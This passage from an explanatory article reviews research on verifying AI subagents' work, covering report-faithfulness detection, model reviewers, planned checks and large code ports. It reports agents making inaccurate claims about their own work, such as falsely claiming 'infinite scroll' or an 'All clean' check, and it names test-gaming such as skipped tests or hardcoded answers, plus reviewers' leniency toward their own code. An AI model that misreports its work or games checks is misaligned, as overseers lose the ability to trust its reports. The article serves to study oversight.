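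In one report, an agent claimed to have built a list with "infinite scroll", which loads more entries as the user scrolls down, but the code used a "Load more" button. FaithDetector flagged the difference, but the same model missed it when given a plain request.

For that comparison, Yang and colleagues gave GPT-6 Astra the same reports and records and asked, "Can you find any unfaithful claims in the report?" They scored both methods on 2,356 claims from 409 reports. Most of the rates below come directly from the paper, and the false alarm rates follow from them:

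| | FaithDetector | Plain request |
|---|---|---|
| Unfaithful claims flagged (catch rate) | 87.0% | 59.7% |
| Faithful claims flagged (false alarm rate) | 2.2% | 4.2% |
| Flagged claims that were unfaithful (precision) | 90.9% | 78.8% |
| Unflagged claims that were unfaithful | 3.3% | 9.8% |
| Macro-F1 | 93.06% | 80.42% |

F1 combines the catch rate, which machine-learning researchers call recall, with precision:

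F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

An F1 score combines precision and recall, and is low if either is low. Macro-F1 is the simple average of two F1 scores, one for finding unfaithful claims and one for recognising faithful ones. FaithDetector scored 88.91% and 97.21% on these, which average 93.06%. The plain request scored 67.92% and 92.93%, so most of the 12.64-point gap in macro-F1 comes from the unfaithful claims.

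Macro-F1 averages the F1 scores for the two classes, which keeps good results on the larger class from hiding failures on the smaller one. The published rates imply that about a fifth of the claims were unfaithful. A detector that passed every claim would be right about 80% of the time, but its macro-F1 would be about 44%.

The plain request is probably closer to what an orchestrator would do without special instructions. It missed two in five unfaithful claims even with the full record available, while FaithDetector missed about one in eight. FaithDetector also had a set procedure and output format, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the gain came from the categories.

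FaithDetector's score may also be somewhat too high. Yang and colleagues both designed the detector and labelled the claims, and they acknowledge that the labels and the detector may share errors. They had not tested it on reports from subagents or in private company projects. Some of its false alarms occurred because it was too strict. For example, when an agent claimed that an installation had created a certain file, FaithDetector flagged the claim because the agent had not looked for the file afterwards, although the installation normally creates it.

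### Accurate reports of faulty work

FaithDetector measures whether a report matches the record, but a report can match even when the work is wrong. In the plugin case, the agent assured the developer of a normal start because a 19-millisecond test with a simulated client had passed. In the faithful version that Yang and colleagues suggest, the agent would report that the simulated test had passed and that a real start still had to be checked. FaithDetector should accept that report even though the plugin would still hang, but the orchestrator would at least know what to test next.

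Some faults don't leave such a clear gap. *DMAIC-Bench* (Peng, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on statistical tasks based on industrial quality control, in which some steps are valid only if an earlier result meets a set condition. For example, if the measuring instrument accounts for more than 30% of the variation in the data, later analyses that depend on it are invalid. The models made the right decision 92% of the time when the condition held, but only 19% of the time when it failed and they should have stopped or changed course.

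In 174 of those wrong decisions, the agent correctly reported that a condition had failed, then ran the analysis that the failure ruled out. Every number in such a report could match the record, so to catch the error, a checker would also have to know that the failed condition invalidates the analysis that follows.

Peng and colleagues assessed the record of each agent's work separately from its report, because an agent can run an invalid analysis without relying on it in its conclusions. Industrial quality experts reviewed a sample of reports from 11 agents. They estimated that the reports relied on invalid evidence at 47% of the points where the agent should have stopped or changed course (interval 31% to 61%).

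### The cost of reading the record

If reports are this unreliable, the orchestrator could read the full record instead. *The Orchestrator's Tax* (Garg, 2026) describes a session in which Garg used Claude Code to restructure part of a program, with four subagents running at once. The orchestrator suggested checking on them, and he agreed. The tool returned a subagent's entire raw transcript, tens of thousands of tokens of reasoning and tool output, instead of a short status update. The same thing happened at a second check.

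The transcripts stayed in the orchestrator's context, so every later model call included them. Over 50 calls, a 30,000-token transcript adds 1.5 million tokens of processing, though developers may pay a reduced rate for repeated text. Garg worries more that the clutter distracts the model, even when its context window has plenty of room left. The distraction could therefore also make the orchestrator worse at checking other subagents' work.

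Garg describes a single session and didn't measure any loss of quality. According to the orchestrator, the status checks had used more tokens than the duplicated work of four subagents. Garg had no token counts to confirm this and treated it as the orchestrator's account rather than a fact. His remedy was a standing instruction not to fetch a full transcript to answer a simple question.

That rule makes sense for progress updates, but it would be a poor way to decide whether to accept finished work. A separate checker such as FaithDetector can read the record in its own context and return only the claims it flags as doubtful, with the evidence for each. The developer still pays for reading the record once, but the orchestrator doesn't have to keep it in context for the rest of the job. The orchestrator can then open the cited passages when a decision depends on them.

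Subagents can also make their reports easier to check. Yang and colleagues recommend stating, for each important claim, the version it concerns, the test conditions, the supporting part of the record and anything still unverified. In the "All clean" case, the agent had cut the check's output to one line, which stated how many files the tool had checked and that it had applied no fixes. If the agent had quoted that line beside its claim, a reader could have seen that the line didn't rule out errors. Quoting it would have added a few dozen tokens rather than tens of thousands.

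Yang and colleagues have not tested whether such reports lead to better decisions. They warn against rewarding agents only for avoiding false claims, because an agent could then leave out or hedge real achievements. The orchestrator might then redo finished work.

Choosing which claims to look up also reduces the work of checking. Reports in the FaithDetector test contained about six checkable claims on average, many of which would not affect whether to accept the work. Yang and colleagues advise reviewers to concentrate on claims that decide what they accept, merge, deploy or build on. In one session, an agent reported that a fix was "already on that PR", but the pull request had merged more than an hour before the agent created the fix. A reviewer could have caught the error by comparing the two timestamps, without reading the rest of the record.

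## How well models judge finished work

A report can pass FaithDetector and still describe faulty work. To catch the faults, a model has to examine the work itself and decide whether it does what the task requires. This is harder for some kinds of faults than others.

### When checking is easier than doing

Some results are much easier to check than to produce. Finding a mathematical proof can take many failed attempts, but a reader can check each step using only the earlier lines and the rule that step uses. A subagent might need thirty searches to find a source for a fact, while the orchestrator can open the cited page and look for the passage. Checking a sum takes as many additions as doing it, but a short program can repeat them with almost no compute. Each of these checks has a definite place to look and a clear stopping point.

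In *Groundability, Not Scale Alone*, Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026) connect this to the old computer science idea of having a program return evidence that a simpler program can check. For example, a program that claims a large number isn't prime can return two factors, which anyone can multiply to check the claim without trusting the program.

Checking whether work is complete is nearly as hard as doing it. Suppose a subagent has to find every lawsuit against a company and returns 12. The orchestrator can confirm those by opening 12 documents, but it has to search again, at least as thoroughly as the subagent did, to learn whether there is a thirteenth.

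Code has the same problem. A patch, the set of changes an agent makes to a program, shows what the agent changed but not what else it should have changed. Guo and colleagues collected 154 attempts by GPT-5.4 to resolve issues in open-source Python projects. Of these, 101 were defective, and in 76 of those the agent had left out a necessary branch, check or piece of code.

In one issue, Django, a toolkit for building websites, accepted values other than true and false where only those two made sense. The agent added a check that rejected anything not in the list (True, False), along with a test. But Python treats the number 1 as equal to True, so the check still accepted 1. A reviewer can expose the fault in seconds by trying 1, but it is hard to think of trying it.

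Guo and colleagues also took 15 correct patches and deleted one necessary piece of logic from each. GPT-4.1 caught 53% of these faults without help and all of them when told what was missing. The same hint raised the catch rate of Llama-3.1-8B, a very small model, from 7% to 100%. Even a weak reviewer can confirm a suspected omission, but an orchestrator usually has nobody to tell it what might be missing.

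### Twenty requests in a row

Cuadron and Gupta (2026), in *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, tested whether coding agents notice their own mistakes, and whether other models notice them instead. Their benchmark, BOBA-Bench, consists of 280 chains of 20 requests, which they drew from the histories of 140 open-source Python projects. It works as follows:

1. A request comes from a stretch of project history in which the developers changed both the program and its tests. The new tests must fail before the developers' change and pass after it.
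2. A language model writes a specification from those tests and the developers' messages, without seeing the developers' solution. Three models from different families then have to agree that the text is specific enough.
3. The agent receives the specification and the current code. It can edit the code, run it and write its own tests, and it submits when it believes the request is done.
4. Hidden tests grade the new behavior and everything that should still work from before. The agent doesn't learn the result.
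5. The next request starts a fresh conversation on whatever code the agent left, right or wrong.

Ten models attempted every chain eight times. A chain counts as complete if the code passes all the hidden tests after the twentieth request. The models completed 51% of chains on average, from 39% for Claude Opus 4.8 to 67% for Claude Opus 5.5. Four of the models also attempted a smaller set of chains in three other harnesses, and completed no more of them than in the original harness.

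BOBA-Bench tests whether an agent can judge if a finished piece of work is good enough to build on. An orchestrator needs this judgment, but the benchmark doesn't test an orchestrator. A single agent handles the requests in sequence, so no agent divides up the work or reads another's report.

### What the success rates compare

Cuadron and Gupta contrast the 51% with the average of 95% that agents completed when they received requests one at a time. In a separate experiment in the same paper, agents carrying out a single request on the developers' own code had a similar success rate of 93–97%, depending on the model.

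The contrast is less dramatic than it looks because small error rates compound over many requests. An agent with a 95% chance of success at each of 20 requests would complete them all without a mistake only 36% of the time. The agents in BOBA-Bench did so in just under 40% of attempts, close to that figure. The 51% figure is higher because it counts only the final code, so it includes chains in which an agent made a mistake and later repaired it.

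Inside the chains, agents completed 66–84% of individual requests. A request also counts as incomplete if a test from an earlier request is still failing. Across 55,545 graded requests, agents introduced a new fault in 8.6%, and in another 18.3% the only faults were old ones. The gap between 95% and 66–84% therefore mostly reflects earlier mistakes that were left unfixed. Only 27% of the tests that failed during a chain ever passed again.

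### How an unnoticed mistake spreads

A mistake also makes later requests more likely to fail. According to Cuadron and Gupta, a request on broken code fails about twice as often as one on working code. Part of that difference could arise because the requests that follow a mistake are harder anyway. To separate the two, they had three models attempt the same requests from the developers' correct code:

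| | Failure rate on the developers' code | Failure rate after the agent's own unnoticed mistake | Difference in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 13.1% | 21.8% | 8.7 (−2.2 to 20.4) |
| GPT-6 Astra | 13.5% | 28.5% | 15.0 (5.7 to 24.8) |
| Kimi K3 | 5.6% | 25.0% | 19.4 (12.4 to 27.2) |

These rates count only failures of the new request's own tests, not the old fault. The effect is clear for two of the models and uncertain for Fable 5. The general quality of agents' code doesn't seem to explain it. When the earlier code had passed every hidden test, agents did nearly as well on their own code as on the developers', a difference of between −3.6 and +0.8 points.

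Agents ran tests before 97% of their submissions, but a passing run of the tests available to them was almost no evidence that the work was right. The hidden tests for the request were failed by 8.3% of the submissions that followed a passing run, compared with 8.6% of all submissions. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) gives a similar example of a model that submitted work in every trial but solved only 44% of the tasks according to an external check.

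Many of the mistakes would be hard to see from the latest request. In one chain, GPT-5.6 Sol worked on Cleo, a library for building command-line programs. For request 8, it correctly added three decorators, which give a function extra behavior. Two of them also had to work when used alone. Request 9 was to let programmers combine all three on one function. In a new conversation, GPT-5.6 saw that the decorators were only one commit old, concluded that there was no earlier behavior to preserve, and rewrote them. The combination worked, and all 41 tests that GPT-5.6 ran for that part of the program passed. But the two decorators that had to work alone no longer did, and they stayed broken for the rest of the chain.

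A reviewer who compared this code with request 9 would have found everything the request asked for. In 38.5% of the chains that failed, the first failure was like this one: the new request's tests all passed and only earlier behavior broke. An orchestrator that checks each piece of work only against the brief for that piece is likely to miss such faults.

### Ten models review the same code

Cuadron and Gupta then asked whether a second model could catch errors the first one missed, using the same ten models as reviewers. They took 109 wrong implementations from each model's chains and paired each one with a correct implementation of the same request by the same model. Every reviewer judged all 2,180 implementations, half of which were wrong.

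The reviewer worked in a fresh container and did not know who had written the code. It could read the code, run it and write its own tests, but it did not have the hidden tests. It was limited to 60 model calls and 45 minutes of running time for its tools. It could then accept, reject or abstain.

| Reviewer | Wrong code accepted | Catch rate, at most | False alarm rate | Youden's J | Pairs judged correctly |
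|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 77.0% | 23.0% | 7.8% | 0.15 | 18.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 54.9% | 45.1% | 41.5% | 0.04 | 12.9% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 88.9% | 11.1% | 2.8% | 0.08 | 9.7% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 40.4% | 59.6% | 58.4% | 0.01 | 8.6% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 41.6% | 58.4% | 57.1% | 0.01 | 8.3% |
| Kimi K3 | 92.4% | 7.6% | 3.5% | 0.04 | 6.7% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 92.9% | 7.1% | 1.2% | 0.05 | 6.5% |
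| Claude Opus 4.8 | 94.8% | 5.2% | 1.6% | 0.03 | 4.8% |
| GLM-5.3 | 94.4% | 5.6% | 1.2% | 0.01 | 3.9% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 90.5% | 9.5% | 1.2% | −0.02 | 3.7% |

The catch rate here is 100% minus the share of wrong code accepted. It is an upper limit because it includes reviews that ended without a decision, which count as neither acceptances nor rejections. This matters mainly for GLM-5.3-Flash, whose J is about 10 points lower than the other columns imply, so it must have left about 5% of its reviews undecided.

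Overall, the reviewers were right 53% of the time, slightly better than the 50% expected from a coin flip. With half of the code wrong, accuracy is (1 + J)/2, so the average J of 0.04 gives 52%. The one-point difference may come from rounding and undecided reviews.

Seven of the reviewers accepted nearly everything, including wrong code. The three GPT models rejected much more, but they rejected correct code almost as often as wrong code. GPT-6 Astra accepted the correct version and rejected the wrong one in 8.6% of pairs. Judging from its other rates, it did the reverse in about 7.4%. It gave both versions the same verdict in the remaining 84%, so it seems to have reacted more to the request than to the implementation.

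When Opus 5.5 judged the two versions in a pair differently, it was usually right. It judged 18.8% of pairs correctly and, by the same calculation, got only about 3.6% the wrong way round. But it accepted both versions in nearly three quarters of the pairs.

If 15% of subagents' results were faulty, as in the earlier example, a check with Opus 5.5's rates would lower the residual error rate only to 12.8%. A check with Astra's rates would lower it only to 14.6% and would reject 50 of every 85 correct results. Meeting that example's 1% limit would require a catch rate of about 95%.

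A second opinion from another lenient reviewer would add little. Jarmak points out that two graders that pass everything agree perfectly without judging anything. Each GPT reviewer was also much more lenient with its own code, accepting 68–82% of its own wrong implementations but only 37–52% of other models'.

Access to tools did not solve the problem. In 94–98% of reviews, the reviewer wrote tests that ran and exercised the code, and counting only those reviews changed each rate by at most two points. The tests themselves may be at fault. In a related experiment, four models wrote tests from the specification alone, and the developers' correct code passed only 30–56% of the resulting test suites. When tests can fail on correct code, a reviewer who sees a failure has to guess whether the code or the test is wrong.

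Some of the code counted as wrong may also have been defensible. Another model examined the chains' failures and attributed 795 of 4,787 to a hidden test that was stricter than the specification or conflicted with it. No reviewer could be expected to catch those. If the same share (about 17%) applied to the review experiment and Opus 5.5 accepted all of those items, it would still have accepted about 72% of the code that was clearly wrong. This adjustment is rough because nobody checked the model's labels by hand.

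### Why reviewers do better in other studies

Other recent studies report better reviewers. In the table below, J is the catch rate minus the false alarm rate. For *Agentic Code Reasoning*, J is calculated from the accuracy on an evenly split sample.

| Study and reviewer | Evidence available | Catch rate | False alarm rate | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cuadron and Gupta: Opus 5.5 | Code and tools | 23% | 8% | 0.15 |
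| Shen and colleagues: three Claude 5.5 models | Code and tools | 41% | 9% | 0.33 |
| Guo and colleagues: automatic checks, then a small or older model | Generated tests and error analysis | 76% | 66% | 0.10 |
| *Agentic Code Reasoning*: Opus 4.5 | Code and the official tests, without running them | – | – | 0.86 |
| Guo and colleagues: GPT-4.1 | Results of the official tests | 100% | 0% | 1.00 |

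The closest comparison with BOBA-Bench is *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* by Shen, Zhang and Wang (2026). They had Claude Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 review 90 patches that agents had written for Django. All 90 had passed a benchmark's ordinary tests, but 55 were wrong by a stricter standard. The reviewers could run the code and write tests, and each reviewed every patch at three effort settings, which control how much work a model does before answering.

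Across all 810 reviews, the models rejected wrong patches 205 times out of 495 and correct ones 27 times out of 315. Opus 5.5 caught 33% of the wrong patches at low effort and 55% at high effort. In the BOBA-Bench review, it caught at most 23% at high effort.

The amount of code is a plausible reason for this gap. Easier faults are an unlikely one, since the wrong patches in the Django study had already passed tests written by people. Cuadron and Gupta report that the developers' solution to a typical BOBA-Bench request changes 73 lines, compared with 7 in SWE-bench Verified, the benchmark from which the Django issues came. The BOBA-Bench description is also more than three times as long. A BOBA-Bench reviewer therefore has more requirements to check and more existing behavior that the change could have broken. Neither study varied the size of the task, so this explanation is an inference.

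The Django result is also less certain than it looks from the counts. For 32 of the 55 wrong patches, the issue may not require the behavior that the failing test checks. When Shen and colleagues left those patches out, they no longer found evidence that more effort catches more errors. Two of the three authors work for a company whose product runs such a reviewer on every code change, although the paper concludes that no setting is a strong gate.

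Evidence improves a model's judgment much more than effort does. In *Agentic Code Reasoning* (2026), Opus 4.5 could read the official tests but not run them, and it correctly judged 93.0% of 200 patches, half of which were correct. Opus 4.5 is older than any of the Claude models in the BOBA-Bench review, so a stronger model doesn't explain the result. Because it had the tests, the reviewer had to work out whether given code would produce a given result rather than think of what could be missing, which is much closer to checking a step in a proof. The sample was also random, so it probably included some patches with obvious faults.

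Guo and colleagues also gave reviewers the results of the official tests. GPT-4.1 and GPT-OSS-120B then judged all 122 patches correctly. This needed little judgment, because the same tests had determined which patches counted as defective. But it shows that the reviewers had struggled because of the evidence they had been given, not because they couldn't interpret it.

Other kinds of extra evidence helped less. With only the patch, GPT-4.1 caught 27% of omissions in a small set of Django tasks. Qwen-2.5-Coder-32B, a mid-sized model, caught 17% when it had the agent's full execution record. When Guo and colleagues organized the material into an unchecked list of requirements, changes and possible gaps, GPT-4.1 caught 91% of defects but rejected 86% of acceptable patches. A list of possible problems makes a reviewer more likely to reject any patch, good or bad, unless it can check which problems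 are real.

An orchestrator rarely has the official tests, so Guo and colleagues tried to replace them. Their system generates a test from the issue and runs it on the original code. If the test fails because the requested behavior is missing, the system keeps it and runs it on the patched code. It also looks for errors that the patch introduced. A model decides the cases these checks don't settle. The system caught 76% of defective patches but also rejected 66% of acceptable ones, mostly in cases left to the model.

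### After a check fails

To measure how much detecting errors helps, Cuadron and Gupta repeated the chains and told the agent that verification had failed whenever a request left hidden tests failing. The message didn't identify the problem, but the agent received its specification again and had one chance to repair the code before the next request. Average completion rose from 51% to 59%. GLM-5.3 gained the most, from 46% to 69%, while GPT-5.6 gained only one point.

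More than 40% of chains still failed, even though the hidden tests provided a nearly perfect check. Most models got fewer than half of the newly failing tests to pass, and a fault in the twentieth request got no repair round. Repairs also added 3–9 percentage points to the share of chains in which an agent broke something that had worked, probably because the repair started in a fresh conversation and the agent had to rediscover how the code worked.

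If the gain were proportional to the catch rate, a model reviewer that caught 23% of faults would raise completion by about 2 points instead of 9, before any harm from false alarms. *Autonomous Code Review* (Shakhabov, 2026) found no gain in a small test of review and repair together. GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5 reviewed each other's patches for 12 GitHub issues, and each could then revise its own. In the 40 runs that finished, 36 patches failed hidden tests before the review, and all 36 still failed afterwards. The pass counts don't show whether the models missed the faults in review or failed to fix them afterwards.

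In a separate experiment, five models failed the next request about as often after a repaired mistake as after work that had been right from the start. The failure rates were 3–12% after a repaired mistake, 4–17% after correct work, and 23–31% after an unrepaired mistake. The repaired mistakes may have been the easier ones, so these rates don't prove that repair caused the whole improvement.

Agents repair more of their mistakes when told what is wrong than when told repeatedly that something is wrong. Opus 5.5 repaired 44.5% of its mistakes in one round when it received the names of the failing tests. When the message said only that something was wrong, it repaired 16.8% in one round and 28.8% in four. But it also broke working behavior more often when given the test names, in 12% of rounds compared with 7%.

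It may also help to return the work to the agent that did it. After seeing the names of the failing tests, GPT-5.6 repaired 46% of its mistakes when its original conversation continued and 28% in a new conversation. For Kimi K3, the rates were 47% and 33%. The mistakes were not the same in both conditions, so the comparison is rough. The results favor systems that keep a subagent's conversation open after it reports, such as Anthropic's hosted agents, over those that start a new subagent for each correction.

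False alarms are tolerable if they are rare. Cuadron and Gupta rejected correct submissions at random in a version of the test where the conversation continued. When they rejected one in ten, completion was at most 2 points lower than with a perfect check. When they rejected half, most of the benefit of checking disappeared. With fresh conversations, Opus 5.5 completed 67% of chains when half of its correct submissions were rejected, 76% with a perfect check and 69% with no check. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol rejected more than half of the correct code they reviewed, so they probably wouldn't help as checkers in such a system, even if they caught every fault.

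Cuadron and Gupta recommend that multi-agent systems send the result of an external check directly to the subagent, not just to the agent that delegated the work. An orchestrator that paraphrases the result may leave out the name of the failed test, the detail that helped most.

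## Tests and acceptance criteria set in advance

A reviewer of finished code has to guess what might be missing, and the reviewers in the BOBA-Bench study mostly guessed badly. An orchestrator can avoid some of that guessing by writing down the conditions a result must meet before the work starts. It can base them on what each part is for and which later parts will use it, without being influenced by a plausible answer. It can also write some of the conditions as code, so that running the code determines whether a result passes.

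Such a test is only partly an external check. Running it takes no judgment, but the orchestrator still has to decide what to test.

### How VeriMAP writes checks into the plan

Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Verification-Aware Planning for Multi-Agent Systems*, describe VeriMAP, a system whose orchestrator (the "planner") writes the checks at the same time as the briefs. It works as follows:

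1. The planner splits the task into subtasks and records which ones depend on which.
2. For each subtask, it writes an instruction and fixes the inputs and outputs. Each has a name and a set format, so a later subtask can pick up an earlier result without interpreting prose.
3. It writes several verification functions for each subtask. A verification function is a condition on the output, either as Python code that the system runs or as a plain-language instruction that a verifier model applies.
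4. A cheaper model, the executor, does the subtask. It sees its own instruction and the earlier outputs it needs, but not the user's original task.
5. The system applies every verification function, and a single failure rejects the output.
6. The executor tries again with the error message or the verifier's explanation, up to three attempts in all.
7. If the third attempt fails, the planner receives a record of the failure and writes a new plan, and the work restarts from the beginning. After five rounds, the system gives up and reports failure.

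The planner doesn't see the benchmark's own tests or answers, so it has to work out what a correct result would look like.

One competition problem asks for a number x that does not solve the equation (1 + a)x⁴ + x³ − (3a + 2)x² − 4a = 0 for any value of a. The executor rearranged the equation into a formula for a, found that the denominator is zero at x = 2 and x = −2, and returned both numbers. In a comparison system, a general-purpose verifier accepted the same answer because both numbers make the denominator zero.

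VeriMAP's planner had written a Python function that substituted each candidate into the original equation. At x = −2 all the terms cancel, so −2 solves the equation for every a. The check failed and returned that explanation, and the executor's next answer, 2, was correct. The planner could write this check without knowing the answer.

### VeriMAP's gains and escaped errors

Xu and colleagues tested VeriMAP on school mathematics (GSM8K), competition mathematics (Olympiads), short programming tasks (HumanEval and the harder BigCodeBench-Hard) and questions that require several news articles (MultiHopRAG). GPT-4.1 planned the work and the much weaker GPT-4o-mini did the subtasks. The table shows the share of tasks each system got right. The generic verifier is a model given only the subtask's instruction as its criterion.

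| System | MultiHopRAG | HumanEval | BigCodeBench-Hard | GSM8K | Olympiads |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single GPT-4.1 agent | 68.4% | 90.2% | 36.5% | 91.8% | 40.8% |
| Plan without checks | 67.0% | 78.9% | 28.4% | 57.2% | 21.4% |
| Plan with generic verifier | 77.6% | 89.0% | 28.4% | 87.0% | 29.0% |
| VeriMAP | 78.2% | 93.9% | 40.5% | 93.6% | 41.2% |
| Generic verifier, no replanning | 73.2% | 86.5% | 28.4% | 82.0% | 23.6% |
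| VeriMAP, no replanning | 75.4% | 91.2% | 31.1% | 89.2% | 32.0% |

VeriMAP outperformed planning without checks by 11 to 36 points. Its lead over the single agent was much smaller, with 3 more tasks solved out of 74 on BigCodeBench-Hard and 2 more out of 500 on Olympiads. Delegating to a weak model without checks made results worse on every benchmark, so much of VeriMAP's gain just made up for that loss. The extra cost was on the order of a tenth of a cent per task.

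Replanning raised VeriMAP's score by about 9 points on each of the two hardest benchmarks. It added nothing to the generic verifier's score on BigCodeBench-Hard, probably because that verifier rarely rejected anything and so rarely triggered a new plan. But this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the verification functions, because VeriMAP also introduced the fixed inputs and outputs.

The results depended on the planner. With OpenAI's o3 as the planner, VeriMAP beat a single o3 agent by 9.8 points on Olympiads but trailed the generic verifier by 10 points on MultiHopRAG. With Claude Sonnet 4 as the planner, it trailed the generic verifier by 14 points on MultiHopRAG. All of these models are older than the ones that reviewed code in BOBA-Bench.

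Xu and colleagues also report how often each system accepted a wrong result or rejected a correct one. The table below combines these rates with the accuracy scores. It treats the rates as shares of all tasks because that reading best fits the accuracy scores. The generic verifier's figures for HumanEval don't quite match, so its entry is approximate.

| Benchmark | Correct results that VeriMAP rejected | Residual error rate, VeriMAP | Residual error rate, generic verifier |
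|---|---|---|---|
| MultiHopRAG | 6% | 22% | 23% |
| HumanEval | 20% | 3% | 13% |
| BigCodeBench-Hard | 53% | 55% | 72% |
| GSM8K | 0.4% | 6% | 13% |
| Olympiads | 2% | 58% | 70% |

On BigCodeBench-Hard, VeriMAP accepted 31 programs, 17 of which were wrong, and rejected 16 of the 30 correct ones. Its catch rate was 61% and its false alarm rate was 53%, giving a J of only 0.08. The generic verifier accepted all 74 programs. On Olympiads, VeriMAP accepted nearly every wrong answer despite running an average of 11 Python checks per problem. Its checks improved the work by prompting retries, but a person who received the accepted results would still have had to recheck most of them.

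### Separating validity from feedback

Reboot, Wang and colleagues' system for translating C programs to Rust, separates checking whether work is acceptable from advising how to improve it. Its validity mechanism checks whether the work meets the objective, regardless of the status the worker reports. Its history mechanism tracks successive attempts for progress or loops and suggests what the worker should do next. Both are useful because advice cannot establish that the result is correct, and rejection alone gives the worker little help. In BOBA-Bench, a bare message that verification had failed raised completion from 51% to 59%.

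Two agents do the validity checks. A validator runs the tests and looks for cheating, such as skipped tests or answers written directly into the code. A code reviewer then checks the validator's results and confirms that the program has no "unsafe" blocks, where the Rust compiler does not enforce some of its memory rules. A manager agent gives the feedback and can read the code but not change it. An ordinary program enforces the order of steps, so the manager cannot send work to final cleanup before both checks are done.

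A half-translated program usually doesn't run, which makes it hard to test. Reboot therefore removes features from the C program in stages until only a small working program is left, and adapts the tests to each stage. It translates the smallest version first, then restores the features one stage at a time. Each version has to pass its tests before work on the next begins. For mujs, a program that runs JavaScript, the smallest of the 17 versions could do little more than print text.

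Wang and colleagues translated six such interpreters of 6,000 to 23,000 lines, once each. The runs took 28 to 90 hours and cost $460 to $1,780. All six translations passed every test that Reboot had been given, but they passed only 62% to 92% of the separate tests that one of the researchers wrote and Reboot was never given.

The known tests also could not separate a good translation from a poor one. Wang and colleagues had the same agents translate mujs in one piece rather than in stages, and both versions passed all 187 known tests. They then ran both versions on 9,853 tests from a public JavaScript suite, all of which the original C program passes. The version built in stages passed 84% and the other passed 36%.

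The compiler provided a broader check than the tests because, outside unsafe blocks, it enforces its memory rules on every line of code, including lines that no test reaches. Wang and colleagues put 20 old security flaws back into mujs before another translation. Many of these flaws had caused memory corruption, which no longer occurred in the Rust version, although some now crashed the program instead. Two flaws that could exhaust the program's stack memory remained.

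### The Bun port

The largest published example is the rewrite of Bun, a program that runs JavaScript outside a web browser. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how Claude agents moved Bun's 535,496 lines of code from the language Zig to Rust in 11 days in May 2026. Jarred Sumner, who created Bun, supervised about 50 dynamic workflows, with up to 64 agents running at once. The work would have cost around $165,000 at Anthropic's public prices. This is a first-hand account by an employee of Anthropic, which owns Bun, and nobody repeated the port with fewer checks to see which ones mattered.

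By Sumner's account, three kinds of checks carried the work:

- **Reviewers.** Two agents reviewed each implementer's code. They saw the change but not the reasoning behind it, and their instructions were to assume that it was wrong. One found that the new code handed a piece of memory to a library to close later and then freed it at once, which would have freed it twice. The code had compiled without complaint.
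- **The compiler.** Once the code existed, the Rust compiler listed about 16,000 errors. The workflow divided the list among the agents and used it as their queue of tasks.
- **The test suite.** Bun's existing tests are in TypeScript, so they worked on the Rust version without translation. On Linux there were 60,624 tests with nearly 1.4 million individual assertions. The number of failing test files fell from 972 to 23 in two days, and eventually every test passed on all six platforms.

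Sumner doesn't report what fraction of errors the reviewers caught. The tests were a much stronger standard than checks an orchestrator invents for a new task, because they existed before the port and covered behavior users already relied on. Gergely writes in *What can we learn from Bun's rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* that anyone repeating the exercise would need an extremely robust test suite, an engineer who knows the code very well, and a willingness to spend heavily without knowing how well it will work.

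Sumner still did a lot himself. He spent three hours with Claude working out how each pattern in the Zig code should look in Rust, then read the resulting guide. He tried the process on 3 files before starting on all 1,448. For most of the 11 days, he watched the workflows and read their output. When he found a recurring fault, he changed the instructions that had produced it instead of correcting the code by hand. Before merging, he confirmed that the tests were really running, tried commands on his own machine, and read much of the Rust code alongside the original Zig.

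By July, users and developers had found 19 regressions, things that worked in the Zig version but not in the Rust one. Sumner reports that the team fixed them all. Most came from code that looks the same in both languages but behaves differently. For example, the Zig program added a file to a list inside an assertion, a statement that checks an assumption. The Rust version of that assertion is left out of the builds users receive, so the step that added the file was left out too. As a result, the feature worked in test builds but broke for some users.

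In another case, an agent left a placeholder value of 64 where the Zig program had used 2,048. This cut the number of long filenames that Bun could hold from 8.4 million to about 270,000. Some real projects exceeded the new limit, though evidently none of the tests did. The lower limit also exposed an old indexing error that the agents had copied from the Zig code.

Kelley (2026), in *My Thoughts on the Bun Rust Rewrite*, objects that a test suite that had missed so many bugs in the Zig version could hardly be relied on to check a million lines of new code that no person had fully reviewed. Kelley created Zig and had fallen out with Sumner, but the argument does not depend on who makes it. The tests could show that the new program matched the old one in the cases they covered, but not that the old behavior was right. The 19 regressions show that the tests also missed some differences between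 the two programs.

Some outside evidence suggests that the port achieved its aim of fewer memory errors. Prisma, a company that runs customers' software on Bun, repeated a test for a known memory leak. The old version's memory use passed 900 megabytes after about 96 rounds, while a preview of the Rust version stayed below about 120 megabytes over 4,096 rounds. However, the compiler's guarantees were weaker than in Reboot's translations. Bun's *Rust codebase audit* (2026), which an AI system wrote a week after the merge, counted 13,365 unsafe blocks.

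### Criteria that repeat a misreading

A check that the orchestrator writes can't correct the orchestrator's misunderstanding of the user. Suppose a user asks for the board members of 50 companies, meaning only the current ones, but the orchestrator takes the request to include everyone who served in the past year. It writes that into the brief, and its test confirms that each row has a name, a company and a source dated within the year. The subagent follows the brief and the test passes, but the list includes people who have left their boards. A stricter check would make this worse, because a subagent that happened to return only current members would fail for leaving people out.

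VeriMAP's design makes such errors hard to notice. The executors don't see the user's request, so they can't point out that the brief departs from it. The planner writes a new plan only after a check fails, and with these errors every check passes. Xu and colleagues don't report how many accepted errors began with the planner, but they acknowledge that a weaker planner may produce worse checks as well as worse plans.

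Some designs have people write the criteria. *VeriLA* (Sung, Kim and Zhang, 2025) has practitioners define each agent's role, its expected input and output, and the standards for judging it. For an agent that subtracts numbers, the standards include whether the answer is right, whether it is in the expected format, and whether the agent had enough information to do the subtraction. A separate classifier, trained on people's pass or fail labels, then predicts which results are faulty. The standards therefore come from outside the orchestrator, but people have to write criteria and label examples for each type of agent, so the method suits repeated work better than one-off requests.

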